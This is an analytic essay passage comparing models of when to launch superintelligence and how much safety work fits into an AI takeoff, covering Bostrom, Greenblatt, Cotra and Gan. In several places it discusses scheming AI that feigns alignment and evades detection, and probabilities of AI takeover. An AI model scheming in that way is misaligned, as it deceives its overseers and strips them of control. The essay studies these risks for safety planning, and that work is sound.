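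E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀ · e^(−kt)) / m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch, the chance that it succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

which takes ln(p₀/p*) / k years. Since m₁ is tiny, this is nearly Binder's rule, with the ordinary death rate of 2.5 percent a year in place of the extinction rate.

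The arithmetic for a starting risk of 50 percent gives these results:

| Rate at which risk falls (k) | Best delay | Risk at launch | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | None | 50% | 700 years |
| 10% a year | 9.5 years | 19% | 899 years |
| 50% a year | 4.8 years | 4.6% | 1,190 years |
| 200% a year | 1.9 years | 1.2% | 1,322 years |

These rates are continuous, so 200 percent a year means the risk drops by 86 percent in a year. Bostrom's tables use yearly drops instead. A yearly drop of 50 percent corresponds to k = 0.69 and a delay of 3.9 years.

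An early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. At 2 percent a year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of success by one percentage point. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and each loses a 50 percent chance of a very long life, a loss equivalent to 1.25 percentage points. Waiting is not worthwhile at any rate below about 2.4 percent. At 200 percent a year, waiting is very worthwhile at first, but little risk remains after two years. The longest optimal delay is 9.6 years, at a rate of about 8 percent a year.

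The best launch date also depends on the starting risk. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that launching immediately is best when the starting risk is 1 percent, unless nearly all of that risk disappears within a year. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 58 years. If safety doesn't improve at all, the best choice is never to launch, because 99 percent is above the 97 percent limit.

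Bostrom then adjusts the value of life after launch. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, centuries of extra life count for much less, and the best delay for a 50 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after launch is also twice as good, the delay shrinks to 6.7 years. Finally, he accounts for the fact that few people would stake their life on a coin flip to double the years they have left. Studies in health economics suggest that the value of a lifespan grows roughly as its length to the power 0.74, so someone would want at least a 60 percent chance of doubling it before risking death. This raises the delay to 8.4 years, when the launch has a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

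People of different ages should want different launch dates, which these averages don't show. Under the basic formula, with k at 10 percent and a starting risk of 50 percent, someone with eight years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should call for an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

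### Safety progress in phases

A constant k implies that a year of safety research achieves as much on today's systems as on the one that developers finally launch. Bostrom thinks this is wrong. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real thing under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, so he expects a burst of progress that slows down as they solve the easier problems. (How a month of delay early in takeoff compares with one near the end is a matter of dispute.)

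In his multiphase model, risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year until AGI is available, and then follows the schedule below. The last column shows how the risk changes if it is 50 percent when AGI arrives.

| Phase after AGI is available | Length | Yearly drop in risk | Risk at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 20% or 15% |
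| Fourth | Unlimited | 2% | Falls slowly |

Bostrom solves the model for eight scenarios, with AGI between 0 and 20 years away. If launching today would carry a 50 percent risk, the best pause after AGI arrives ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years, and in half of the scenarios it is 1.3 years. If the risk today is 1 percent, launching without a pause is best in every scenario. If it is 95 percent, the best pause is up to 6.3 years when AGI is available immediately, but much shorter when AGI is 20 years away, because research has removed most of the risk by then.

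The pause lengths largely reproduce the assumed schedule of safety progress. In 32 of the 44 cases with a pause in Bostrom's table, the pause ends exactly when one of the phases does, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Safety progress suddenly slows at those points, so waiting stops being worthwhile. The model therefore gives a good reason to pause while progress is fast, but the pause lengths come from guesses about how long fast progress lasts.

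In another version, the decision-maker can also bring AGI forward. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20 percent, and research lowers it by 10 percent a year in the meantime. The best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch, 3.7 years ahead of the original date. Safety improves slowly before AGI is built and faster during the pause, so building AGI sooner brings the faster progress forward. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

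Hurrying and then pausing is much riskier if the pause fails. In the same example, the risk at launch is 10.5 percent for a developer that hurries and then pauses, 11.8 percent for one that does neither and launches after five years, and 20 percent for one that hurries and then finds it cannot pause. Bostrom writes that it's unclear who leads the field and that any lead amounts to a few months, so a developer acting alone would probably lose its lead long before 1.3 years were up. He also doubts that anyone can do much to change when AGI arrives, and puts more weight on the pause.

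The model doesn't include a takeoff, since AGI is either unavailable or ready to launch. A slow takeoff might provide some of the benefit of a pause, because researchers would spend years working with systems close to the final one. In a takeoff of a few months, they would get that experience only if developers paused. The model also leaves out any state hazard (risk that accumulates over time) from a finished system before its launch.

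Bostrom also considers that the world may become more dangerous once AGI is near, for instance through new bioweapons. If the death rate doubles at that point, the longest pause for a 50 percent risk falls from 4.1 to 1.3 years. If a medical breakthrough instead cut the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, the pause in the scenario with immediate AGI and a slower third phase would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to nearly 15 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

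### Launching on evidence

In a further version, developers don't know the risk in advance, as they did in the earlier ones, but learn about it from safety tests. The risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Developers run a new test each time research has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. A system with a 20 percent risk fails a test 20 percent of the time, so a single pass does little to rule out a moderate risk, but several failures in a row are strong evidence of a very high one.

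The best plan is then to launch earlier if the system keeps passing its tests and later if it fails, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, with AGI available immediately, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected outcome by less than 4 percent in every scenario, but Bostrom assumed weak, infrequent tests, with only two in the first 16 months. The benefit also depends on developers holding back a system that fails.

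### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Several concern who would keep developing AI during a pause. Development might move underground or to less cooperative countries, a national security exemption might shift it to the military, and parties to a treaty might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. Drawing attention to AI's strategic importance could also intensify competition between states.

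Other dangers are political. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters. If warnings are ignored and no disaster follows, the people who gave them could lose credibility. Badly written rules might add paperwork without improving safety. The campaign for a pause could turn some supporters to extremism, or unite AI companies against safety researchers. A pause might also cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another.

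The remaining four concern time and enforcement. People would be exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, which better AI might have reduced. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, causing capability to jump when it ends. Enforcement might require a powerful control apparatus and push society towards totalitarianism. Finally, a temporary pause could become permanent.

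Bostrom's equations include none of this, but the last item is easy to add. With a 50 percent starting risk, AGI available now and no discounting, a 1.3-year pause raises expected remaining life from 700 to about 1,000 years, while a permanent ban would leave people with 40. The pause is then worthwhile unless it has more than a 31 percent chance of becoming permanent. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the limit is only 8 percent. The fear that a pause will backfire is therefore a much better argument against pausing if one already thinks the launch is fairly safe.

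Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead by taking extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more of the listed dangers, and a tightly enforced international ban has the greatest risk of becoming permanent. He also sees some promise in a short-term agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

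### Leaving out future generations

Many readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its moral starting point. One said that any earlier generation following this reasoning would have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Another pointed out that people alive today care about more than their own lifespans, since they also want their children to live well and the world not to end.

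Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible ethics, and that it is useful to work out the implications of each part separately. He said that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours haste. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than all possible future people equally. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, which seems right.

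Even a little concern for the future makes the best delay much longer. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their expected lifespan for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. People's remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. Immediate launch was no longer best in any of the cases in Bostrom's table. Binder's model gives the future the most weight, since only extinction counts against waiting. With a starting risk of 50 percent and k at 10 percent, its best delay is 39 years, compared with 9.5 in Bostrom's.

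Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a longer life. Cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later, might save people who die during a long delay, and so might ordinary medical progress. The reply was that both would justify waiting longer, but that few people sign up for cryonics and research on ageing has been slow. Another reader noted that a failed launch might be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models count every failure as a quick death, so allowing for this possibility would lower the acceptable risk.

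### The assumed rate of safety progress

The other main weakness is that Bostrom has no measurement of k, the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. With a 3 percent discount rate, the delays in his tables range from zero to 825 years, and one reader didn't know what to conclude from such a range. Bostrom had advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He relies instead on the overall pattern, in which long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls moderately slowly.

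The pattern depends partly on the assumption that risk falls by a constant proportion each year. Suppose risk starts at 50 percent and falls by two points in the first year. If it keeps falling by 4 percent of its current level each year, the basic formula gives a delay of about 7 years. If it falls by two points every year, as in McAleese's linear approach, the best delay is about 16 years, because each later year of research reduces risk as much as the first.

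Safety progress in these models also depends only on the date and on whether AGI exists. A 3.6-month pause therefore removes 30 percent of the risk whether ten people or a million AI researchers work on safety during it. The reduction from a real pause would depend on how much safety work could be done in that time and how much of it AI systems could do.

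## Greenblatt: how much safety labour fits between capability levels

Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate how much safety labour fits between capability levels in September 2025. He works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that nobody can fully trust. His estimate appears in a comment on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a forum post defending the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

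In a quickly written comment, Greenblatt asked whether alignment can keep up with capability if an AI company spends 5 percent of its resources on alignment throughout takeoff. The 5 percent excludes work the company would do anyway for commercial reasons, such as stopping a model from gaming its scores when the gaming spoils a training run. He assumed the company never slows down or spends more, except briefly. He guessed all the inputs and called the modelling poor, but he showed most of his steps, so readers can check them and change the numbers.

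The estimate has two parts, one for before and one for after AI becomes capable enough to take over all safety work. Greenblatt calls such a system deferable AI. It is more capable than AI that fully automates AI research, but it may not beat the top human experts at everything.

### Up to the hand-off

Greenblatt supposed that AI would triple the research labour of an AI company in late 2028, overtake the best human programmers in late 2029, and become deferable in late 2030.

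| Period | Calendar years | Speed-up of safety research | Years of research done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to late 2028 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Late 2028 to late 2029 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Late 2029 to late 2030 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | | 9.5 |

The speed-ups assume that the AI systems cooperate and that people are fairly good at getting work out of them. The table leaves out growth in the number of safety researchers. If the last two periods lasted six months each, the same speed-ups would yield a total of 3.25 years of research over those periods instead of 6.5, and if they lasted three years each, the total would be 19.5. The first period may also be shorter than Greenblatt supposed, since Anthropic's staff were already reporting large speed-ups in April 2026.

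Two things can go wrong at the hand-off. First, the AI might be scheming, meaning that it pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims. Greenblatt put the chance of this at 40 percent without special effort. He guessed that a 5 percent budget would cut it to about 15 percent if spent well, and to about 25 percent if spent the way he expects companies to spend it. He assumed that handing safety work to a scheming AI is fatal. Second, an AI that isn't scheming might still lack the judgement or motivation for research that nobody can check.

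| | Default allocation | Ideal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| AI is scheming | 25% | 15% |
| AI is unfit for the work, if it isn't scheming | 60% | 20% |
| Combined risk, calculated from the rows above | 70% | 32% |
| Combined risk, as Greenblatt gives it | about 70% | about 25% |

Greenblatt's default figures are consistent, since 0.75 × 0.40 gives a 30 percent chance of success, or a 70 percent risk. His ideal figures give 0.85 × 0.80, or a 68 percent chance of success, which implies a 32 percent risk, slightly higher than the 25 percent he states. He later added that the 60 percent risk behind the 0.40 was too pessimistic, but he didn't give a replacement. If it were 40 percent, the overall default risk would be 55 percent.

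Both columns assume the same budget, so the whole difference comes from how well the company uses it. Greenblatt's 60 percent includes cases where the safety team never seriously attempts a hand-off, and he notes that some of its other plans might work. He doesn't derive any of these risks from the 9.5 years of research, so we can't tell from the estimate how much they would rise in a shorter takeoff.

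### After the hand-off

Once people have handed alignment work over to AI systems, those systems have to align their own successors while the company spends 95 percent of its resources on capability. Greenblatt assumes that humanity is safe if at least 100,000 AI agents can each do 20 years of work before capability rises by three standard deviations, and that AI takes over otherwise. These are presumably standard deviations of human ability, in which case three separate the average person from roughly the top 1 in 700.

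If the agents work at 40 times human speed, 20 years of work take half a calendar year. Greenblatt thought it 65 percent likely that capability would rise by three standard deviations within that time, which leaves a 35 percent chance of success. But he guessed that the agents would get faster as they improved, becoming three times as fast after one standard deviation and ten times as fast after two, allowing for limited compute. The table shows the shortest takeoff that passes his test if capability rises steadily and speed increases only when the agents reach the next level.

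| Standard deviations gained | Days | Speed relative to humans | Years of work per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 13 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 1 to 2 | 13 | 120 | 4.3 |
| 2 to 3 | 13 | 400 | 14.3 |
| Total | 39 | | 20 |

Thirty-nine days is 0.11 years, about twice the 0.05 years that Greenblatt gives. If speed rises smoothly between levels, the minimum is 0.056 years, or about three weeks, which is close to his figure. He gives the AI systems perhaps an 80 percent chance of keeping up. Combined with his totals for the first part, this makes the overall risk 76 percent under default allocation and 40 percent under ideal allocation.

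About 70 percent of the work in this calculation comes from agents more than two standard deviations above the first ones. Their work can be trusted only if earlier agents have already aligned them. The first agents do only 1.4 years of work each before capability rises by one standard deviation. A later post, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, guesses that the first agents might get a year or two. On that guess, takeoff would be close to the fastest that passes Greenblatt's test.

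### When the labour cancels

Greenblatt observed that anything that makes AI labour more plentiful or effective should mostly help both fields. The standard research equation makes this precise. The illustrative calculation below doesn't come from his comment.

Let L be the total research labour of AI systems and s the safety share. Write the research equation once for safety knowledge and once for capability, then divide the first by the second:

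dS/dA = (δ_S / δ_A) · (sL)^(λ_S) / ((1 − s)L)^(λ_A) · S^(1−β_S) / A^(1−β_A)

This is the safety knowledge gained for each unit of capability gained. If both fields have the same exponent on labour, λ, then L cancels:

dS/dA = (δ_S / δ_A) · (s / (1 − s))^λ · S^(1−β_S) / A^(1−β_A)

When the two exponents are equal, neither time nor the amount of labour, L, appears on the right-hand side. Ten times as many AI researchers would reach each capability level sooner, but with the same safety knowledge. If the exponents differ, the right-hand side keeps a factor of L^(λ_S − λ_A). With exponents of 0.4 for safety and 0.7 for capability, ten times the labour roughly halves the safety knowledge gained per capability step, since 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5.

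Suppose a capability step takes 12 months at the starting level of labour, safety research yields 10 units of knowledge in that time, and β = 1 in both fields.

| Exponents (safety, capability) | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 10 units in 3.8 months | 10 units in 1.2 months |
| 0.4, 0.7 | 5 units in 2.4 months | 2.5 units in 0.5 months |
| 0.7, 0.4 | 20 units in 4.8 months | 40 units in 1.9 months |

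Nobody knows which row is right. Redwood Research expects safety work to gain more from extra thinking, relative to extra compute, than capability work does. Safety research may depend less on large experiments, which would explain the difference. If Redwood is right, the last row is the best guide, and a large increase in AI labour would help safety more than capability.

The cancellation applies only when takeoff is fast because labour is plentiful. If takeoff is instead fast because capability research is easy (a larger δ_A), the company reaches the next level with less labour, so safety research gets less labour too. Doubling δ_A halves the safety knowledge gained per step. Human researchers and experiments that take a fixed time also contribute less in a shorter takeoff.

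Measured in labour, Greenblatt's test requires 100,000 agents to work for 20 years, or 2 million agent-years. A company that puts 5 percent of its labour into safety puts 19 times as much into capability, so by then it will have put 38 million agent-years into capability. If returns are equal, AI keeps up when three standard deviations of progress take at least that much labour. The agents' speed doesn't affect the result, because faster agents also shorten takeoff. Greenblatt guessed their speed and the length of takeoff separately, which probably overstates the danger of a very short takeoff if fast agents cause it.

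### How much labour is enough

The estimate began as a reply to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Greenblatt had asked whether the book's argument would still hold after a million AIs, somewhat smarter than humans, had each spent 100 years on alignment. Habryka thought it very unlikely that anyone could get that much work from them without a substantial pause or slowdown.

He then pointed out that Greenblatt's reply used a tenth as many agents and a fifth as many years, which makes 2 million agent-years instead of 100 million. He found the smaller figure less surprising but still disagreed with it. Greenblatt said that the larger figure had only been an example of a situation far removed from current techniques, and that the differences in agents and years were both within his margin of error. He added that extra parallel agents might contribute very little.

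The larger requirement is 50 times the smaller one. If agents and years are interchangeable and the budget still covers 100,000 agents, this raises the shortest safe takeoff from three weeks to almost three years. Habryka was therefore probably right that the larger requirement cannot be met at full speed, unless the number of agents grows enormously.

The supply of labour is just as uncertain. On Greenblatt's numbers, the company has at least 80 million agent-years of AI labour per calendar year. A commenter in a separate forum discussion guessed 3 million, with a fifth going to alignment. Even at that lower rate, two months would provide as much alignment work as about 10,000 top experts could do in eight years. The commenter thought this would probably be enough unless takeoff was very fast, alignment was very hard, or progress on it needed a lot of compute. The other person in that discussion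 objected that the argument assumes the AI systems are already aligned, and that aligning them may be the hardest part.

In the discussion under Raemon's post, Nate Soares doubted that people can pile up lots of "dumb labor" into an alignment solution, that finding a problem makes it possible to fix, or that humans can tell when research is on the right track. In the equation, his view corresponds to a λ_S close to 0. With λ_S at 0 and λ_A at 0.7, ten times the labour would cut safety knowledge per capability step to a fifth. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, replied that much will have changed by the time anyone can build superintelligence, and that those changes substantially lower the risk without removing it.

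### Whether safety research gets worse feedback

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Greenblatt was far too pessimistic about AI systems that aren't scheming. He argued that by the time AI can take over safety work, capability research will also involve judgement and tasks that are hard to check. An AI that can do either kind of work should therefore be able to do both, unless it is deliberately holding back.

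Greenblatt answered that a company can get good capability work from an employee who doesn't care about its mission, but conceptually difficult alignment work may require someone who does. A large population of AI researchers could also drift away from its goals over time and remain productive at capability research. Shah replied that the drift could just as easily damage capability research and leave safety research intact. Greenblatt argued that the danger would remain even if both outcomes were equally likely. If only safety research fails in 10 percent of cases and only capability research fails in another 10 percent, the first group still adds up to 10 percentage points of risk. Shah thought these figures were too high because two such similar kinds of research would usually fail together.

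They agreed that capability research gets better feedback at present. Shah attributed this mainly to capability researchers being able to work on existing systems, while much alignment research has to wait for future ones. This difference should shrink by the time of the hand-off. Greenblatt thought part of it would remain, because a scheming AI tries to avoid detection. Shah answered that several kinds of alignment research don't require real schemers. For example, researchers can test safeguards on models they have trained to be malicious. Shlegeris noted that it's unclear whether such progress would reduce the risk of scheming.

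Poor feedback can lower either δ_S or λ_S. If it makes every safety researcher half as productive, it halves δ_S and therefore the safety knowledge gained per capability step, at every takeoff speed. If it mainly stops large numbers of researchers from building on one another's results, it lowers λ_S, and the loss grows with the amount of AI labour. Shah and Greenblatt didn't separate these effects, although only the second makes a labour-driven fast takeoff worse for safety than a slow one.

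### Slow takeoff may go with hard alignment

Greenblatt's test fixes the required work at 20 years per agent, whatever the speed of takeoff. Eli Lifland objected that the required work probably depends on takeoff speed. Takeoff might be slow because small experiments and theory reveal little about large AI systems. Extra thinking would then achieve less in both capabilities and alignment research, so researchers would have more time for alignment but would also need more. In the equation, δ_A and δ_S would both be low, which would cancel part of the benefit of a slow takeoff.

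Greenblatt mostly agreed but gave a reason for the opposite link. If intelligence has a simple core that someone could discover largely from first principles, he would expect alignment to be harder, and the discovery could presumably also make takeoff fast.

Lifland thought the link should push Greenblatt's probability further from one half. Suppose takeoff allows 5, 20 or 80 years of work per agent, with equal probability. The table compares an optimist and a pessimist about how much work alignment needs.

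| Years of work needed (equally likely) | Chance of success, no link | Chance of success, slowest takeoff always has hardest alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 10 or 40 | 67% | 100% |
| 10, 40 or 160 | 33% | 0% |

If takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are unrelated, the optimist fails when a fast takeoff coincides with hard alignment, and the pessimist succeeds when a slow takeoff coincides with easy alignment. A perfect link between the two rules out both cases. The real link is surely much weaker, so it would change Greenblatt's 80 percent less than a perfect link would.

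Lifland's argument applies to a takeoff that is slow because research is hard. A company that slows down by choice gains time without making alignment any harder. Forecasters can therefore accept that a naturally slow takeoff would add little safety and still favour a deliberate slowdown.

### Dividing AI labour in crunch time

Ajeya Cotra proposes using much more than 5 percent of AI labour for protection during crunch time, the short period when AI can do much of the research but the most dangerous systems don't yet exist. She was a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy when 80,000 Hours interviewed her in October 2025, and has since moved to METR. She wants companies to redirect as much AI labour as they can from capability research to alignment and to defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Some of that labour could also help people negotiate and make better decisions.

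In Cotra's proposal, a company can choose how much of its AI labour goes to making AI more capable, from nearly all of it at full speed to none in a complete pause. If takeoff would otherwise last a year, she would like it to last ten years or more. She prefers slow, steady progress to a long pause followed by a jump.

The table uses the cancellation formula to estimate roughly what different shares would achieve. It assumes λ = 0.5 and β = 1 in both fields and scales the results so that those for Greenblatt's 5 percent equal 1.

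| Safety share | Safety knowledge per capability step | Length of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 13 | 3.1 |

Raising safety's share of labour from 5 to 50 percent more than quadruples the safety knowledge gained per step and makes the step only 38 percent longer. The delay is small because, at λ = 0.5, the last researchers added to a large capability team contribute little. At λ = 1, the same change would nearly double the length of the step and multiply safety knowledge per step by 19.

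The 0.1 percent row corresponds to Cotra's main fear. She thinks a company with AI labour worth 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety because it is afraid of falling behind. The biggest AI companies all plan to use AI to make AI safe, but Wiblin notes in his summary of the interview that none has committed to a figure. Cotra wants them to raise the safety share gradually as AI improves, since large companies struggle to change course suddenly. She also wants them to report how they divide staff time, AI labour and model training between safety and capability.

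Cotra's plan needs at least six months in which AI is useful for safety and still controllable. It fails if AI goes from modest ability to superintelligence within days or weeks. It could also fail in a longer takeoff if the first automated researchers are good at improving AI and bad at everything else. She thinks this is less of a problem for technical safety than for policy or moral philosophy, because much technical safety work resembles ordinary machine learning research. The companies could also use their AI researchers to fill such gaps.

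Outside funders might also be unable to get AI labour at all. The leading company might keep its best models to itself, or charge as much for compute as it could earn by using that compute to train its next model. Cotra suggests funders hold shares in chip makers, or own chips and rent them out until crunch time, so their wealth rises with the price of compute. They would still need a company's permission to run its latest models. She expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other at the start of crunch time, and still willing to sell access to their models.

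Redwood Research describes the safety share as a tax, the effort needed to keep AI trustworthy as a fraction of the effort spent on capability. A 5 percent share is a tax of 5.3 percent, and a 50 percent share is a tax of 100 percent. Redwood says the tax could be negligible if someone finds a method that works at every capability level, or as high as 1,000 percent, which would take 91 percent of all research effort. A company could make time for this work by using up its lead over competitors. Redwood gives trusted AI systems a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead, provided the hand-off itself goes well. These systems might also gain time by making agreements with rivals or sharing safety methods.

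Companies could agree to spend half their compute on safety so that none loses its relative position, but Cotra warns that this would probably break antitrust law. A government could require the same share, but she doubts that regulators yet have the technical knowledge to tell safety research from capability research.

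## Gan: dividing compute between capability, safety and customers

A regulator that can't tell safety research from capability research could require companies to publish all of their safety work. A company that labelled capability research as safety work would then pay for the research and have to share the results with its competitors. The idea comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by AI Futures Project that lists four ways for the United States to slow AI development.

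Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has since built a model around an example in that post. In the model, one AI company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

### Four ways to slow down

AI Futures Project worked out these options in less than a week and calls them tentative:

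- **Pause.** Companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which leaves none for training.
- **Compute floors.** Companies spend at least 70 percent of compute on outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research. This leaves 5 percent for capability research.
- **Model lag.** Companies may use AI systems for AI research only if those systems finished training at least nine months earlier.
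- **Risk cap.** Independent assessors estimate the existential risk from each company, which has to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month.

The group would start with a pause as a stopgap, then move to either compute floors or a model lag, and finally to a risk cap. It thinks a well-run cap would work best, because a company could also meet it by choosing safer designs or withdrawing a misaligned model. But a cap takes the most preparation, and companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates.

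The post illustrates the cap with an example in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Takeoff here is the period from AI that can replace a company's programmers to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, it carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The cap lowers that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The American lead is only four to eight months, but the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it copies much from American models and methods.

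AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and gives the takeoff and risk figures only "for the sake of example". Gan likewise presents the results as implications of those figures, not as estimates.

### The equations

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. The company's compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability research gets a share x of it, safety research gets s, and customers get the rest. With Gan's numbers filled in, the equations are

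dF/dt = φ(F) · (x · K)^0.5

dS/dt = 0.086 · a · y(s), where y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(s / 0.05)

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The capability equation is the standard research equation with λ = 0.5. The function φ(F) represents how much AI systems help with research, and it rises tenfold over takeoff. Compute grows eightfold over 18 months, so research at the end is about 28 times (10 × √8) as fast as at the start. The company takes 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three months to cover the second.

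Each 0.69 increase in safety knowledge, S, halves the hazard at every later capability level. The parameter a is safety productivity relative to Gan's fitted value. At a = 1 and the usual safety share of 5 percent, a month of research lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Half of this progress needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models the company already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Putting all compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, therefore makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

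In the hazard equation, h is state hazard per month and k is step hazard per unit of capability gained. At full speed the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Gan assumes that half the cumulative hazard at full speed is state hazard, and that three quarters of the total falls in the second half of the capability range, so most of the hazard comes in the last three months.

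In Gan's baseline, the rate of safety progress depends on safety's *share* of compute, not the total amount. A 5 percent share produces no more safety knowledge per month at the end of takeoff than at the start, even though it is eight times as much compute and much better AI researchers are using it. This is pessimistic, and Greenblatt expects AI labour to speed up both safety and capability research. Some variants of Gan's model do let safety research speed up with compute or capability.

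### Fitting safety productivity

Gan derives the monthly rate of 8.3 percent from the AI Futures example, in which risk falls from 75 to 40 percent. He attributes the whole fall to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute stays constant and safety keeps its usual share. This is equivalent to a fall in cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51. Twelve months of research at 8.3 percent a month multiply all later hazard by 0.36, which reduces 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting a year with the first system adds 0.02, which brings the total to 0.51.

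This probably makes safety research look too productive. AI Futures expected a risk cap to produce the fall, and under that cap companies would also monitor their systems more closely and withdraw dangerous ones, but Gan attributes the whole fall to a year of research. The model also doesn't reproduce the fall AI Futures expected. When Gan simulates a risk cap that uses up the year of delay, the risk falls only to 64.5 percent, because the simulated company doesn't slow down until its hazard has reached the cap.

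### The minimum time

The cap in Gan's main results is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. Gan chose this level because, at the fitted productivity, it makes the simulated company finish exactly 12 months late. Under the deadline, each stage of capability must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Checking whether any policy can meet both the cap and the deadline takes four steps.

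1. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which implies a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. This is 57 times the cap.
2. Safety knowledge therefore has to halve the hazard 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is about 57.
3. With all compute in safety research, S grows by 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month at a = 1. A halving takes 0.69/0.236, or 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take 17.2 months (before rounding).
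4. The company has 18 + 12 = 30 months. At half the fitted productivity it would need 34.4 months, which is too long. The lowest productivity that fits is 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

No policy can keep both promises below 0.57, whatever order the company does its research in. Success isn't guaranteed above 0.57 either, because the calculation leaves out step hazard and assumes safety research gets all the compute for all 30 months, with none left to build the final system.

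The minimum productivity rises slowly as the cap tightens. Halving the cap requires halving the hazard once more, which raises the minimum from 0.57 to 0.67. With the cap of 1 percent per company that AI Futures suggested, the minimum is 0.64.

Takeoff speed affects the bound by changing how much time is available. The table shows the result of the last step for other takeoff lengths, assuming that the final system is equally dangerous, the cap is the same and the company can still delay for at most a year.

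| Takeoff at full speed | Months available | Minimum safety productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 | 0.95 |
| 18 months | 30 | 0.57 |
| 36 months | 48 | 0.36 |
| 60 months | 72 | 0.24 |

In a six-month takeoff, two thirds of the available time comes from the delay, so the lead over China matters far more than in a five-year takeoff.

### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a policy that comes close to the minimum. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and its capabilities do not improve. It then follows the full-speed path, reaching each capability level exactly 12 months late. Compute has quadrupled by the end of the first year, so a 12.5 percent share supports as much capability research as 50 percent would have a year earlier, and the same holds at every later stage. The other 87.5 percent of compute is free for safety research or customers.

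If safety gets all the spare compute, the policy keeps both promises at any productivity above 0.69. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mostly because the company must also offset step hazard, which is as large as the state hazard at full pace. The final system then needs one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor rule one out.

At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the fitted example. The cap alone does not guarantee a risk this low, since a company that stayed at the cap for 30 months would run a 77 percent risk. Under learn-then-replay, hazard reaches the cap only at the end.

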